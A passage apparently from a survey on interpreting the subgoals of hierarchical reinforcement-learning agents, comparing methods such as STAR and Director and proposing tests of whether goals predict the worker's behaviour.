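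In ten runs per method, STAR learned faster and succeeded more often than GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON on three ant tasks. GARA could not solve even the easiest task. One task required the ant to face a camera before a barrier would open. LESSON, which favours slowly changing features, did not learn a good goal space for this task, probably because the ant's orientation can change quickly. STAR, whose chosen coordinates included orientation, succeeded.

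An observer can infer less about the worker's next movement from STAR's regions than from GARA's. STAR's worker follows points set by the middle level, so an observer who sees only the region knows the general destination but not the next step towards it. The middle level also earns reward for approaching the centre of the region, which may be hard to reach if a wall crosses the region.

In STAR, a designer selects the variables that define the regions. These were *x* and *y* for the ordinary maze, *x*, *y* and height for Ant Fall, and *x*, *y* and three orientation values for the camera task. Maps of the first two tasks show details such as smaller regions around tight corners and a frequently chosen region where the block forms a bridge. Zadem and colleagues did not draw the five-variable regions because they considered this less feasible. A person can still read such a region as a list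 of ten limits, but the list is much harder to picture than a box on a map.

Larger regions are easier to list but less precise. Under certain conditions, including a deterministic environment, Zadem and colleagues limit the loss in return to

[(1 − γ*ᴺ*⁺¹) / (1 − γ)] × (*kR*max + *B*).

Here *N* is the number of steps on the best route, *R*max is the furthest the state can move in one step, and *B* is the greatest distance between two states in the same region. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, increasing *B* by one unit raises the limit by about 99, which is the same as allowing the agent to be one unit further from its target at every step. Smaller regions give a tighter limit, but an observer has more of them to track.

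### Have people tried to read the goals?

Hafner et al., Vezhnevets et al. and Zadem et al. base their arguments for interpretability on figures. None reports a user study or the proportion of goals the worker met. The average distances above for HIRO are closer to what an observer needs, but an average does not show whether the worker missed every goal by a similar amount or met some and missed others badly.

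Klissarov and colleagues also list interpretable goals as an opportunity for research. They note that current methods for relabelling goals in recorded data give limited insight into why the methods select particular states or how those states affect the policy. Knowing what a goal means would not by itself explain why the manager chose it.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded goals could help people investigate failures afterwards and, in some situations, intervene while the agent acts. A person would struggle to monitor the goals live in their ant mazes, where the robot takes 50 actions per second and receives a new goal every eight actions, or 375 goals in a one-minute episode. An automated monitor could keep up, but its designers would need to know which goals reliably predict behaviour.

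*ReShap* (2026) includes a human study of policies in Atari games that researchers could adapt to goals. Participants see a game state and an interpretable version of the policy, then predict the agent's next action. In a separate task, they watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate their trust in each agent on a five-point scale. The prediction task would be more useful for goals, because people may trust a clear picture of a goal even when it poorly predicts the agent's behavior.

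### Measuring whether goals predict behaviour

An observer could begin with the attainment rate, the proportion of goals that the worker meets within a set distance and time. The observer would need to compare this rate with that of an agent that stands still, which would score 100% if the allowed error were 1 unit and every goal were half a unit away. Director's goals may take much longer than eight steps to reach, so its worker would need either more time or a score for partial progress. For feudal goals, the equivalent measure is the cosine of the angle between the requested and actual directions.

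A low attainment rate would not show whether the goals were useless or merely needed a different interpretation. Suppose a manager asks for +10 three times, with these possible sets of results:

| Distances moved | Average error if taken literally | Average error if the observer predicts 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 0.67 |
| −3, 3, 9 | 7 | 4 |

If the allowed error is less than 1 unit, the attainment rate is zero in every row, even though the goal predicts what follows reliably in the first row and poorly in the last. An observer can fairly measure how well the goal predicts by learning what usually follows each goal from one set of episodes and testing the predictions on another. Comparing these predictions with ones made from the state alone would show how much the goal improves accuracy.

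Swapping goals tests whether they influence the worker. In a simulator, researchers can save the agent's state and memory, run it with the original goal, then restore the saved state and memory and run it with a different goal. If an ant at a fork goes east with both an east goal and a west goal, its goal has little effect there. The alternatives should include goals that the manager sets in similar situations, since a worker may respond strangely to one it has never received. For a feudal network, researchers would need to replace all ten recent goals, because the worker receives their sum.

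For Director, an observer could compare three images: the decoded goal, the decoded latent state the agent reached, and the camera's actual view at that moment. A difference between the first two suggests that the worker missed the goal, while a difference between the last two reveals errors in the decoder. Without the second image, the observer could mistake a decoder error for the worker's failure to reach the goal.

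Comparing the latent goal with stored latent states could help detect impossible goals. If the goal is much further from every stored state than real states usually are from one another, an observer has less reason to trust its picture. This check would also flag some new places that the agent could reach, so a flag would not prove that a goal is impossible.

A small network could also learn to estimate velocity from Director's latent states, using the simulator's true velocities as targets. Given a goal, it might show whether an open-armed pose also includes fast forward movement. Its estimates would be less reliable for goals unlike any state in its training data.
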